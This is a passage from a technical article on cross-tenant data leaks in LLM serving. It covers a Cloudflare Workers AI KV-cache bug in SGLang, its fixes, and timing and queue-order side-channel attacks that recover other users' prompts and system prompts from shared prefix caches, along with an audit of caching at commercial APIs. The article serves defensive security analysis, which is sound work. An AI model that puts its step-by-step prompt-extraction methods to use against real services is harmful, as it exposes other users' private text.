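The simplest content test is to place a fact somewhere in a very long prompt and ask the model about it. GLM-5.3 would have failed, because it never processed the prompt. To find the leak itself, the tester has to fill the cache with requests that contain a recognisable marker, send the over-long prompt from a second account, and search the answer for the marker. On an idle test server, the leftover pages are either empty or hold the tester's own earlier prompts, and the output may look like nonsense from the model.

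That may be how an earlier warning went unrecognised. On 6 July, more than seven weeks before Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3, another SGLang user reported on the project's public issue tracker that aborted prefill requests made decode generate garbage. The user described a fault in output quality and did not mention anyone else's data.

### Report, repair and disclosure

Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. Cloudflare says no other model on Workers AI was affected.

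The prefill pool now holds about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window. The patched engine rejects an over-long request before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare compares the pool size with the context length before each deployment. Cornelißen recommends the same comparison to anyone who runs SGLang with separate prefill machines. The engine logs the pool size at start-up, and that size changes whenever the operator changes the weights, their compression or how the model is spread across GPUs.

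Other operators also needed new software. SGLang can move the cache between machines with one of three transfer libraries, Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Version 0.5.21 protects installations that use the first two by default, while those that use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on 19 October. Some fixes arrived only in version 0.5.23, and older branches get none. These faults do not affect a single server that never transfers its cache.

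On the day of the repair, Cloudflare's status page had an entry titled "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors", which, as Digital Matters points out, did not mention that any data had leaked. Cloudflare published its full account 47 days later, on the same day as the SGLang team's post. By then, other operators could install a fixed version. Waiting for that is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a much weaker reason to leave customers uninformed. Cloudflare does not say in its report whether it contacted those affected. On 24 September, between the repair and the full account, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in another product, Containers, which could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk.

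### Late writes into reassigned pages

The SGLang team's post also covers a related class of faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". In an ordinary use-after-free error, a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using a pointer to it after the memory has a new purpose. In the distributed version, the pointer is on a different machine from the memory.

For example, a decode machine reserves page 7 for a request from tenant A and gives the prefill machine the page's address. A cancels the request during the transfer. The decode machine returns page 7 to the pool and assigns it to tenant B while some of A's data is still crossing the network. If that data reaches page 7 after B's own data, B's answer will draw on A's conversation.

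A request that ends at the wrong moment is enough to trigger this fault, even without an over-long prompt. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 also began with cancelled requests. According to Cornelißen, the late writes can occur in SGLang's default configurations going back to the 0.4 series of early 2025. The 155 answers on Workers AI came from the placeholder bug, so they don't show how often late writes have leaked anything.

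To rule them out, the decode machine must keep a page out of use until no more writes to that page can arrive. It can wait for the prefill machine to confirm that the transfer has stopped, but it also needs a rule for when that machine crashes before confirming. The page is unavailable to other requests during the wait, so a rule that requires a very long wait wastes memory.

Local Model Watch's *SGLang v1.0.0公開* (2026), a summary of the notes for the 5 December release, reports a fix for another fault of this kind, in speculative decoding. A faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together, so the engine needs cache space for tokens it may later discard. Near the end of the context window, SGLang had been writing some of the data for these tokens into other requests' regions of the cache.

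### Memory-safety errors that the language cannot see

Each of these three faults resembles a textbook memory-safety error if each page is considered a separate object, but in the programming language the whole pool is a single object.

| Fault | If each page were an object | What happens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder bug | Read of uninitialised memory | The GPU reads old numbers from a live array |
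| Late network write | Write after free | A network card writes to an address the engine gave out |
| Speculative decoding near the limit | Write out of bounds | The GPU writes to a valid position that belongs to another request |

All three violate the engine's rules about which request owns which page, but none has to violate memory safety as languages enforce it, because every access falls inside the live pool and the stale pages contain properly written numbers. "Use-after-free", the SGLang team's name for the late writes, is therefore apt, even though no language runtime would report one. In effect, the engine contains a second memory allocator inside the first, and it must provide the guarantees that a safe language gives to ordinary objects.

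A language with a strict type system could supply some of them. In Rust, a programmer can define one type for a reserved page and another for a filled page, and write the attention code so that it accepts only filled ones. The compiler would then reject any code that passed it a reserved page. But another machine fills the page, and a compiler checks one program at a time. The decode program would have to change the page's type from "reserved" to "filled" based on a message from the prefill machine, and in the Workers AI incident the prefill side treated a rejected request as a finished one. The types would help only if the message also stated how many tokens prefill had written and the decode program compared that number with the prompt's length, which a programmer could do in Python without a strict type system.

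Parts of SGLang are moving to Rust. Version 1.0.0 includes a Rust router, which distributes requests among machines, and an experimental Rust server for the web interface, which is off by default. Both handle requests before they reach the page pool, so neither would have prevented any of the three faults.

### Cloudflare's page tags

On 3 August, just over three weeks before the leak began, Cloudflare had announced a check on this bookkeeping. Every physical page carries a tag, which changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. For each request, the server records which pages the request should use and the tags they should have. Before decode reads from the cache, the server compares this record with the current tags and aborts the request if any differ.

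The check is meant to catch requests that keep using a page after losing it. If tenant A's request still lists page 7 with tag 41 after the engine has given that page to tenant B with tag 42, the tags don't match and A gets an error instead of B's data.

Cloudflare measured the performance overhead on a medium-sized production model with two prefill and two decode instances, using inputs of 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,000. The 95th-percentile latency in the table is the time within which 95% of requests finish.

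| Concurrent requests | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of throughput | 0.53% | 0.38% | 0.79% | 0.43% |
| Rise in 95th-percentile latency | 0.42% | 0.54% | 0.63% | 0.80% |

Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the check's slowdown is near 1%. But the measurements stop at eight concurrent requests, and Cloudflare describes hundreds sharing one cache. Latency also rises slightly with each increase in concurrency, so the slowdown at full load could exceed 1%. Cloudflare limited the slowdown by running the check as a separate batch operation. Building the check into the attention kernel would have created a race between groups of GPU threads.

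The check covers what Cloudflare calls "supported decode operations", and operators switch it on for each deployment, so the announcement does not mean that it was running on GLM-5.3. It would probably have made no difference. Suppose a rejected request has reserved pages 7, 1 and 3:

| Page | Current tag | Tag on record | Written for this request? | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 42 | Yes | The placeholder |
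| 1 | 18 | 18 | No | Part of A's conversation |
| 3 | 65 | 65 | No | Part of B's conversation |

All three tags match because the engine did assign these pages to this request. A tag that changes only on reassignment shows who holds a page but doesn't show who last wrote to it. Going by Cloudflare's description, the check would have let all 155 answers through. It would also miss a late network write, since A's data can arrive in page 7 without changing the tag that B's request expects.

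A second mark could close the first gap. The engine would remove the mark when it reserves a page and restore it once the new data has arrived, and decode would refuse any page without the mark. To catch late writes as well, the prefill machine could include in its data the tag it received at the start. A's late data would then bring tag 41 into a page where B's request expects 42. This check could still miss a late write that covers only part of a page, because the correct tag might remain in place.

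### Rejecting early, clearing pages and comparing checksums

Rejecting an over-long prompt at the outset takes almost no compute, since the engine only has to compare two numbers, and it gives the customer a proper error message. SGLang 1.0.0 extends this approach to configuration, so settings that earlier versions corrected or ignored with a warning now produce an error. But early rejection stops only the mistakes that programmers anticipated, and the next bug that leaves a reserved page unwritten may be unrelated to prompt length.

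Filling pages with zeros before reuse works whatever the reason for the missing data. In the attention formula, a cleared position has $k_i = 0$ and $v_i = 0$, so $s_i = 0$ and its weight is $e^0 = 1$. With one genuine token, the result is

$$o = \frac{e^{s_1} v_1}{e^{s_1} + (n-1)}$$

which contains nobody else's data. The 155 answers would still have been useless and come with a success code, but they would not have contained other people's text.

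Clearing pages may add little overhead. With standard attention, decode reads a request's entire cache once for every token it generates, so for an answer of 1,000 tokens, writing zeros to those pages once adds about 0.1% to this memory traffic. The share is larger for short answers and for models that read only part of the cache at each step. Clearing could also delay the first token, because the engine must finish before the first data arrives over the network, or it will erase the new data. The engine cannot always clear pages in advance, because free pages keep their old contents in case the prefix cache can use them again. These are rough estimates based on how the engines work, and measurements under load could differ.

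SGLang also now has an optional checksum, a short number computed from the data. The decode machine computes one for the cache it received and compares it with the one from prefill. If A's late data has already overwritten part of B's cache, the numbers will differ, but a write that lands after the comparison is not detected. A checksum would have caught the placeholder bug only if it covered all the reserved pages or included the expected length, because both machines would get the same result for the single page that prefill sent. The option is off by default because of its overhead, and it does not yet work with every model architecture. Both machines have to read all the data they check, so the work grows with the length of the prompt, whereas comparing a page tag takes the same time however much data the page holds.

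| Measure | Reserved page never written | Late write into a reassigned page | Request still reading a page it has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rejection | Stops the over-long case only | No | No |
| Clearing on reuse | Stops the leak, but the answer is still wrong | No | No |
| Page tags, as Cloudflare describes them | No | No | Yes |
| Checksum on transfer | Only if it covers every page decode will read | Only if the write lands before the comparison | No |

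These entries are based on how each measure works, not on tests against the faults. No single measure covers all three columns, and only holding pages back until transfers have stopped fully covers the middle one. If an operator could add only one safeguard to early rejection, clearing pages would be a good choice, because it doesn't depend on a correct record of what prefill has written. A wrong record turned a rejected prompt into a leak. Cloudflare's listed fixes for Workers AI do not include clearing.

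## Recovering prompts by timing a shared prefix cache

The Workers AI leak came from a bug and ended when the bug was fixed. A prefix cache shared between customers leaks information even when the engine works as intended, because a prompt that begins the same way as another customer's recent prompt gets its first token sooner. An attacker needs only an ordinary customer account and a way to measure the delay. The attack works only if the provider shares cache entries between customers, which some commercial services have done and others have not.

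### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to draft an email to "my manager John Doe" about delaying a project. An attacker who has worked out the other tenant's prompt up to "manager" sends those words again, followed by a guess at the name. If the first token comes back quickly, the guess was right, and the attacker keeps it and starts on the next word. Otherwise, the attacker tries another name.

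Guessing one token at a time makes the search feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts, but finding each token in turn takes at most 100,000 tries, or 2 million for the whole prompt. Attackers can reduce this number much further by using their own language model to rank the most likely next tokens.

The number of tokens an attacker must guess at once depends on the engine. SGLang's search tree can match prompts token by token. vLLM matches only whole blocks, of 16 tokens by default, so a guess produces no cache hit in a block until all 16 tokens are right. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, calculates that 16 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 allow about $10^{83}$ combinations. That overstates the difficulty of guessing ordinary language, because most of those combinations make no sense. But even if every token were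 among the ten most likely candidates, $10^{16}$ combinations would remain.

Large blocks give much less protection when the attacker knows the text around the secret. Addagada's example is a banking assistant that inserts an account number into a fixed sentence. An eight-digit number has $10^8$ possible values, and perhaps only $10^4$ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes a single guess, whatever the block size.

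### How much time a correct guess saves

Cloudflare's prefill rate for GLM 5.2 is 10,160 tokens per second. If a single request could use all of it, reusing 2,000 cached tokens would save about 0.2 seconds, reusing one 16-token block would save about 1.6 milliseconds, and reusing one token would save about 0.1 milliseconds.

Measurements on other systems are of similar size. On an Nvidia A100 running a seven-billion-parameter model, Addagada found that caching a 2,119-token prefix cut the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. These times came from the server's counters, so they exclude the network delays an attacker would face.

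Whether the attacker can see the saving depends on how much response times vary for other reasons. Let $g$ be the saving and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of this noise. Suppose that the attacker knows the average times for hits and misses, takes the mean of $n$ independent measurements, and calls it a hit if it falls below the midpoint. The mean has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so with normally distributed noise the error rate falls to 5% when

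$$\frac{g/2}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = 1.645, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad n \approx \left(\frac{3.29\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

The table gives the number of measurements needed for each guess at three levels of noise.

| Reused text | Time saved | $\sigma$ = 1 ms | $\sigma$ = 10 ms | $\sigma$ = 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 197 ms | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One 16-token block | 1.6 ms | 5 | about 440 | about 44,000 |
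| One token | 0.1 ms | about 1,100 | about 112,000 | about 11 million |

Because $n$ grows with the square of $\sigma/g$, ten times the noise requires a hundred times as many measurements. Long matches remain easy to detect even when single blocks are almost impossible to detect.

The time a correct guess saves therefore depends heavily on where the secret appears in the prompt. Suppose a form puts a customer's name in its first block, and the attacker knows the 2,000 tokens that follow. A wrong name breaks the match at the start, so the engine reuses nothing. The right name matches the entire form and saves 0.2 seconds, enough to detect in one measurement. If the name came at the end instead, the right guess would save only 1.6 milliseconds more than a wrong one.

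Repeating a measurement is also harder than the formula suggests, because the first probe changes the cache. The engine stores the attacker's guess even if it is wrong, so a second attempt is fast either way. To measure again, the attacker has to push the guess out of the cache and get the victim's text back in. That is possible if the target is a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application puts before every user's message, because the attacker can reload it by using the application. The attacker can't reload a message that someone sent only once, and so gets only one clean measurement for each guess. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of prompt recovery through a relay (a service that forwards requests to model providers), describes replaying the probes without the victim's request to check that the hits came from the victim and not from earlier probes.

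### Three early attacks

Three research groups built working attacks from this idea, each testing on its own server. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) targeted system prompts, which companies often treat as trade secrets. They attacked a chatbot on a local network that ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SGLang 0.3.0. From about 350,000 synthetic system prompts, they gave 200 to the victim chatbot and used the rest to train a model to predict the next token.

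They estimated that each cached token saved this model about 0.45 milliseconds. They timed each guess alongside a prompt they knew would miss the cache, to cancel slow drifts in the server's speed. A single comparison recognised 88% of hits but also mistook 10% of misses for hits. Taking a vote over ten comparisons improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%. If the saving was about 0.45 milliseconds, the accuracy of a single comparison implies timing noise of only about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server must have been very quiet.

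In the full attack, Song and colleagues report recovering tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess took ten comparisons of two requests, so each recovered token took about 111 requests. The 89.0% is not the share of each prompt recovered, because the attack gave up on a prompt after 80 failed guesses at one position. Even the 100 most successful cases averaged only 11.58 recovered tokens, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues attribute these limits to the model that proposed the guesses, not to the timing, so an attacker with a better model would probably recover more.

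Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, assumed that the attacker knows the application's template. They modelled a medical service that inserts six fields into a fixed prompt: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and the type of advice wanted. The service ran on vLLM 0.6.2 with 16-token blocks. The attacker works through the fields in order and uses each recovered field to predict the next, since age and gender make some diseases more likely and a disease makes some symptoms more likely.

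The attacker had five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. Under these limits, the best method for diseases recovered the exact disease entry in 62% of cases, and the best method for whole inputs recovered all the fields in 12.5%. Without the limits, the best result for whole inputs was 49%. A fine-tuned language model recovered 10% of whole inputs without the limits but none within them, because it needed too many attempts. The template also helped the attacker by padding the disease and symptom fields to a standard length, which kept later fields in predictable positions.

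*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers prompts from the order in which answers arrive, without measuring milliseconds. It exploits SGLang's practice of serving waiting requests in order of how many tokens they share with the cache, where a match longer by one token is enough to move a request forward. The attacker sends a group of guesses among filler requests whose position in the queue is predictable. A correct guess comes back with the fillers, ahead of the wrong guesses.

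Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek with three levels of attacker knowledge on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and one A100. Counting partial recoveries, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker had no prior knowledge, 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, and 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts that the attacker knew nothing about, it recovered 56 completely, 102 partly, and no part of the other 22.

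Knowing the template made the largest difference to how many requests the attack needed. For a prompt that asked for a diet and exercise plan, the attack recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests. For a history question, recovering the token "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. These counts exclude filler requests, so the total number sent was higher.

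| | What the attacker knows | Signal | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Many similar system prompts | Time to first token | System prompt | 89.0% accuracy per token, but mostly short fragments |
| Zheng and colleagues | The application's template | Time to first token | Fields in a medical form | Disease 62%, whole input 12.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing, the template or the input | Order of answers | Any prompt, an input or a template | 95% to 99%, including partial recoveries |

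The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. They also describe software from 2024. According to Addagada, vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks, which removes the most fine-grained timing signal from that engine. PromptPeek works only where the scheduler favours long matches. However, all three attacks depend on predicting text, which language models now do much better than in 2024.

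### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for new prompts with a similar meaning. The software converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets the stored answer and the model does not run. GPTCache is a widely used open-source example, with a default threshold of 0.8.

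Because such a cache treats similar prompts as equivalent, an attacker can hit it without the victim's exact words, and doesn't have to search token by token or match whole 16-token blocks. The timing difference is also much larger, since a hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds. Zheng and colleagues could tell the two apart every time. However, the attacker learns only the gist of the prompt and may get details wrong.

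Song and colleagues tested this with requests to draft a meeting agenda about a named patient with a particular medical condition. The attacker wanted to know whether anyone had sent such a request about, say, Alice and heart disease. One probe detected 81.4% of the matching requests, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. False alarms depended on how close the other requests were:

| Victim's actual request | Counted as a match with one probe | With five probes |
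|---|---|---|
| Same name and same condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Same name, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Same condition, different name | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With more probes, the attacker detects more rephrasings but is also more likely to mistake a request about Alice's diabetes for one about her heart. The cache also stores the attacker's own probes, so later probes may match those rather than a customer's request. Song and colleagues chose probes that differed from each other and sent 1,000 unrelated requests after each round to clear the cache.

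Zheng and colleagues searched more broadly, grouping real legal questions by meaning and sending representative questions from each group until one matched. Their success rate ranged from 43% for infringement cases to 100% for traffic accidents, with about 30 test questions in each area of law. A success means the attacker found a question close enough to trigger the cache, which reveals the topic of someone's legal problem but not necessarily its facts.

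A semantic cache can also leak through its answers because, unlike the toy server in the first section, it returns an answer that the model wrote for a different prompt. If that answer repeats the other user's details, the attacker can read them directly. This is a storage channel, so noninterference fails even for an observer who cannot measure time.

### What competing load does to the signal

The early experiments timed servers that the researchers controlled. Customers of a real service compete for the same GPU, which adds the noise $\sigma$ from the worked example. Pennas and colleagues found that hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable at high request rates on every model they tested, because queueing and batching took much longer than the prefill that a hit saved. The signal was stronger with larger models and longer prefixes, and weaker on faster GPUs because they recompute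 a missing prefix sooner.

Abu Bakar (September 2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, studied the effect on a live vLLM server with real users, running an eight-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia GB10. Abu Bakar timed the same prefix before and after caching while simulated clients added a controlled amount of traffic, but did not recover anyone's prompt. The main measure was Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average times divided by their standard deviation, which corresponds to $g/\sigma$ above. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to these results, which come from 12 runs at each traffic level.

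| Simulated clients | Mean $d$ | Measurements for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | about 18 |
| 2 | 0.21 | about 240 |
| 4 | 0.14 | about 550 |
| 8 | 0.08 | about 1,600 |

Only the drop from zero to two clients is statistically clear. The later differences could be due to chance, so the values in the lower rows are rough. The signal seems to collapse as soon as steady competing traffic appears, instead of fading gradually as the traffic grows.

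In a larger experiment of 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of each probe's duration overlapped with simulated requests. Without added traffic, the cached request in a pair was faster 69.5% of the time. This fell to 52.5%, close to chance, at about 61% overlap, but recovered to 58.4% with almost continuous overlap. Abu Bakar suggests that intermittent traffic is worse for the attacker because conditions change between the two requests of a pair, whereas a constantly busy server slows both. Consistent with this, variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted an unreliable signal better than the amount of overlap did. A further test that alternated between three of the conditions, to rule out changes over the day, produced the same ordering.

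The collapse also appeared on a vLLM server spread over two GPUs, where four simulated clients reduced $d$ from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive because another engine was using the same hardware even in the condition meant to be quiet. The evidence therefore covers one engine and one type of GPU, and the signal's strength without added traffic varied considerably between experiments.

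Despite these results, a busy server may not protect its tenants, because an attacker could repeat the comparison and take a majority vote. If the comparisons are independent, a success rate of 69.5% per pair becomes 89.5% after nine pairs, while 52.5% becomes only 56.2%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 15 pairs without added traffic, 90 on a saturated server and 1,100 in the worst case for the attacker. An attacker who also used the size of each time difference, which a vote ignores, would need fewer. Abu Bakar concludes that contention is not a defence, because it disappears when demand is low and an attacker can wait for that.

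However, the number of probes limits many attacks. An attacker cannot collect 1,100 pairs when a victim's message stays in the cache for only a few minutes and each guess allows one clean measurement. Noise can then protect an individual message when traffic is heavy, though an operator cannot count on it. Noise gives little protection to a system prompt that the attacker can reload repeatedly, or to a long document whose reuse saves more than a second.

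Heavy load also limits the attack. PromptPeek recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 simulated users, but much less above that, because new requests pushed the target's cache entries out of GPU memory before the attack had finished. At the request rate that Wu and colleagues assumed, 200 users send less than one request per second in total. A large service is far busier, but it may keep old cache entries in CPU memory or on disk, which would give the attacker more time.

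### Which secrets are exposed

Known documents are the easiest target. Song and colleagues built a summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial model, served all its users through one developer account, and tested whether one user could detect which documents another had uploaded. The documents ran from about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. One probe per document was 89% accurate, with false alarms for 5% of documents. The attacker needs a copy of the document and learns only that somebody used it, but that can be valuable if, for example, it reveals a law firm's secret interest in a company whose merger filings the firm has just uploaded.

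Short fields in a known template are also at risk if they have few plausible values. At 5,000 requests per minute, an attacker can try all $10^4$ account numbers of a known branch in two minutes, while trying all $10^8$ eight-digit numbers would take two weeks. Memory sets a tighter limit, because every wrong guess stores at least one new block. The cache in Zheng and colleagues' experiment held about 15,600 blocks, and once it was full, further guesses would start to push out the target.

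System prompts are vulnerable because they stay the same, often begin with stock phrases, and are cached again whenever someone uses the application. Song and colleagues' results suggest that fragments are more likely to leak than complete prompts. Addagada considers coding assistants and agents especially attractive targets because their prompts often begin with long sections of confidential code or tool descriptions. But an outsider who has never seen the code would find it as hard to guess as any other unfamiliar text.

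Long, unpredictable text is safe from these attacks in practice. Yan and Zhang explain that a probe reveals at most a few bits, so an attacker needs a very large number of guesses to find a secret with many possible values. If the next token of a random access key could be any of 100,000, finding that one token takes 50,000 guesses on average. With the 20 requests per guess that Song and colleagues used, the attacker needs a million requests, which take more than three hours at 5,000 per minute. One unguessable token also protects everything after it, because the attacker cannot test later text without it. PromptPeek got stuck on a Turkish sentence because it did not find the first token in 1,200 requests.

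Most personal messages are harder to guess than a form but easier to guess than a random key. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector of personal information over four collections of prompts and flagged 19% to 27% of the prompts in chat and assistant logs. When they hid the flagged details, a small language model correctly filled in 23% to 53% of them, depending on the collection. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the detector also flags public facts, such as a politician's visit to a city, and because a model of this type normally reads the text on both sides of a gap, while the attacker knows only the text before it.

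A recovered prompt doesn't usually identify its sender. Zheng and colleagues consider this a serious limit on their attack, since most attackers have little use for a disease they can't link to a patient. The limit doesn't apply when the template contains a name or account number, or when the attacker already knows who uses the template. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coworker whose characteristic prompt template distinguishes their requests from everyone else's in the cache.

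## The 2025 audit of prompt caching in commercial APIs

In 2024, customers often couldn't tell from a provider's documentation whether they shared a prefix cache with other customers. Gu, Li and colleagues tested this as ordinary paying customers in September and early October 2024, and reported the results in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They detected caching at eight of the 17 companies they tested, all of which sell access to models through an API. At seven of those eight, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's.

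### How the test works

The auditors used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker", and compared two types of trial. In a hit trial, the victim sent a random prompt one or more times, then the attacker sent a prompt with the same opening and timed the reply. In a miss trial, the attacker sent a new random prompt that shared no opening with any earlier one. Every reply was limited to one token, so the response time was the time to first token. If the victim's requests had no effect on the attacker's, both types of trial should have produced the same distribution of times.

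Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, and common tokenizers turn each letter into one token. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below $10^{-25}$, so accidental cache hits were not a concern. Because every trial used new letters, the attacker's earlier probes could not cause later hits.

In most tests, the two prompts of a hit trial shared their first 4,750 tokens and differed in the last 250. A service that only stored finished answers to identical prompts would show no speed-up in such a test.

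The auditors first tested for caching with a single user, then between two users in the same organisation (a customer account with several members), and finally between two users in different organisations. They tested each wider level only if they had detected caching at the narrower one.

### One test in numbers

The auditors tested OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small, among others. With the two accounts in different organisations, they recorded 250 response times from hit trials and 250 from miss trials, running the trials in random order.

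They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any cut-off time, one can count the share of hit trials that finished sooner and the share of miss trials that did. The test looks for the cut-off at which the hit trials are furthest ahead. Suppose that this largest gap is $h/250$. If the victim's requests made no difference, every ordering of the 500 times would be equally likely, and counting the orderings with a gap at least this large gives

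$$p = \binom{500}{250+h} \Big/ \binom{500}{250}$$

This p-value is the probability of seeing such a gap by chance. Gu and colleagues decided in advance to accept a false-alarm rate of $10^{-8}$ for each audit. They tested three different numbers of victim requests and timed replies in two ways, with their own clock and with times the server reported. Because each of these six tests could raise a false alarm, they divided the threshold by six, to about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$. The table shows the results from their own clock, with gaps calculated from the formula.

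| Victim requests per trial | p-value | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 6 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.20 | 8 percentage points |
| 25 | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 41 percentage points |

Only the last result passes the threshold, by ten orders of magnitude. It probably took 25 requests because OpenAI spread requests randomly over several servers with separate caches, so the victim had to send the prompt many times before the attacker had a good chance of reaching a server that held it. In one series of 25 identical requests from the same user, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took at least 76.

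The auditors ran 44 audits of this type, and the strict threshold kept the chance of any false alarm among them below one in two million. On the chat models, a test with 25 victim requests per trial cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

### Which providers shared their caches

The next table lists the nine models with detectable caching. Average precision measures how well a single response time separates hit trials from miss trials, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The figures use response times the auditors measured themselves, except for Replicate, where only the server's times were available.

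| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | p-value | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | $8.6 \times 10^{-150}$ | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | $5.3 \times 10^{-74}$ | 0.90 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | $9.0 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | $7.5 \times 10^{-38}$ | 0.84 |
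| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.71 |
| Microsoft Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.80 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.78 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.79 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{-31}$ | 0.84 |

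Replicate's p-value is the smallest possible with 250 trials of each type, which means every hit trial was faster than every miss trial. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku matched the providers' documentation, which already described cache sharing within an organisation.

The auditors detected no caching at Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI. One of the auditors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. They report that they used the same procedure for every provider and did not share the results with Together AI before publication.

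### What the timings revealed about OpenAI's embedding model

The audit also found evidence that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not published. Prefix caching works in decoder-only transformers, the type behind nearly all chat models, because no token attends to later ones. In an encoder, every token attends to every other token, so a new ending changes the keys and values of earlier tokens too, and the cached ones can't be reused.

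Embedding models may or may not be decoder-only. With text-embedding-3-small, a prompt only had to share its opening with an earlier prompt to get a faster reply. The embedding still changed with the ending, so the service was not simply returning a stored result. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer.

The embeddings in fast replies also differed from those in slow ones by about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ in each coordinate, perhaps because the cache stored numbers at lower precision. A customer who knew a prompt's usual embedding could in principle have recognised a cache hit from these values without timing the reply, which would make the cache a storage channel as well as a timing channel.

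### What an outside test can and cannot establish

A positive result is a counterexample to noninterference because the attacker's response times depend on whether the victim sent anything, as in the toy server's table. An attacker can see this without knowing the provider's code. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that a service speeds up after any burst of requests. Such a speedup could produce a gap without a shared cache, because miss trials had no burst of victim requests immediately before them. However, 25 requests from another organisation made no detectable difference to GPT-4o mini or Claude 3 Haiku, and at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate a single earlier request was enough to produce the gap.

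The auditors showed that when customers share a cache, an attacker who already has a candidate text could test whether somebody had recently sent it. They also tried to extract prompts token by token, but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. The test's average precision was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for very short prompts.

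A negative result is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek cached prompts at the time, and its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache. The auditors used these counts to confirm that they were producing cache hits, but found no significant difference in response times ($p = 0.75$). They also used the counts to confirm DeepSeek's statement that each user had a separate cache, which they could not have done from timing alone.

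The strict threshold also makes the test miss weaker effects. By the formula above, the first round of tests needed a gap of at least 27 percentage points. If a repeated prompt reached a server holding its cache entry only a fifth of the time, the test would usually find nothing, however fast those hits were. The auditors would have missed the cache sharing in the OpenAI embedding model if they had stopped at five victim requests.

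Results for one model also don't apply to a provider's other models. On Azure, all customers shared the embedding model's cache, but the auditors detected no caching for GPT-4o mini.

### What providers changed, and what they promise now

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

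Providers now publish more about their caches. The next table draws on documentation, as of late 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Prompt caching*), and two companies that host open models, W&B and T-Systems (*Prefix caching*).

| Service | Who can reuse an entry | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher price |
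| OpenAI, earlier models | The same | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours, depending on the setting |
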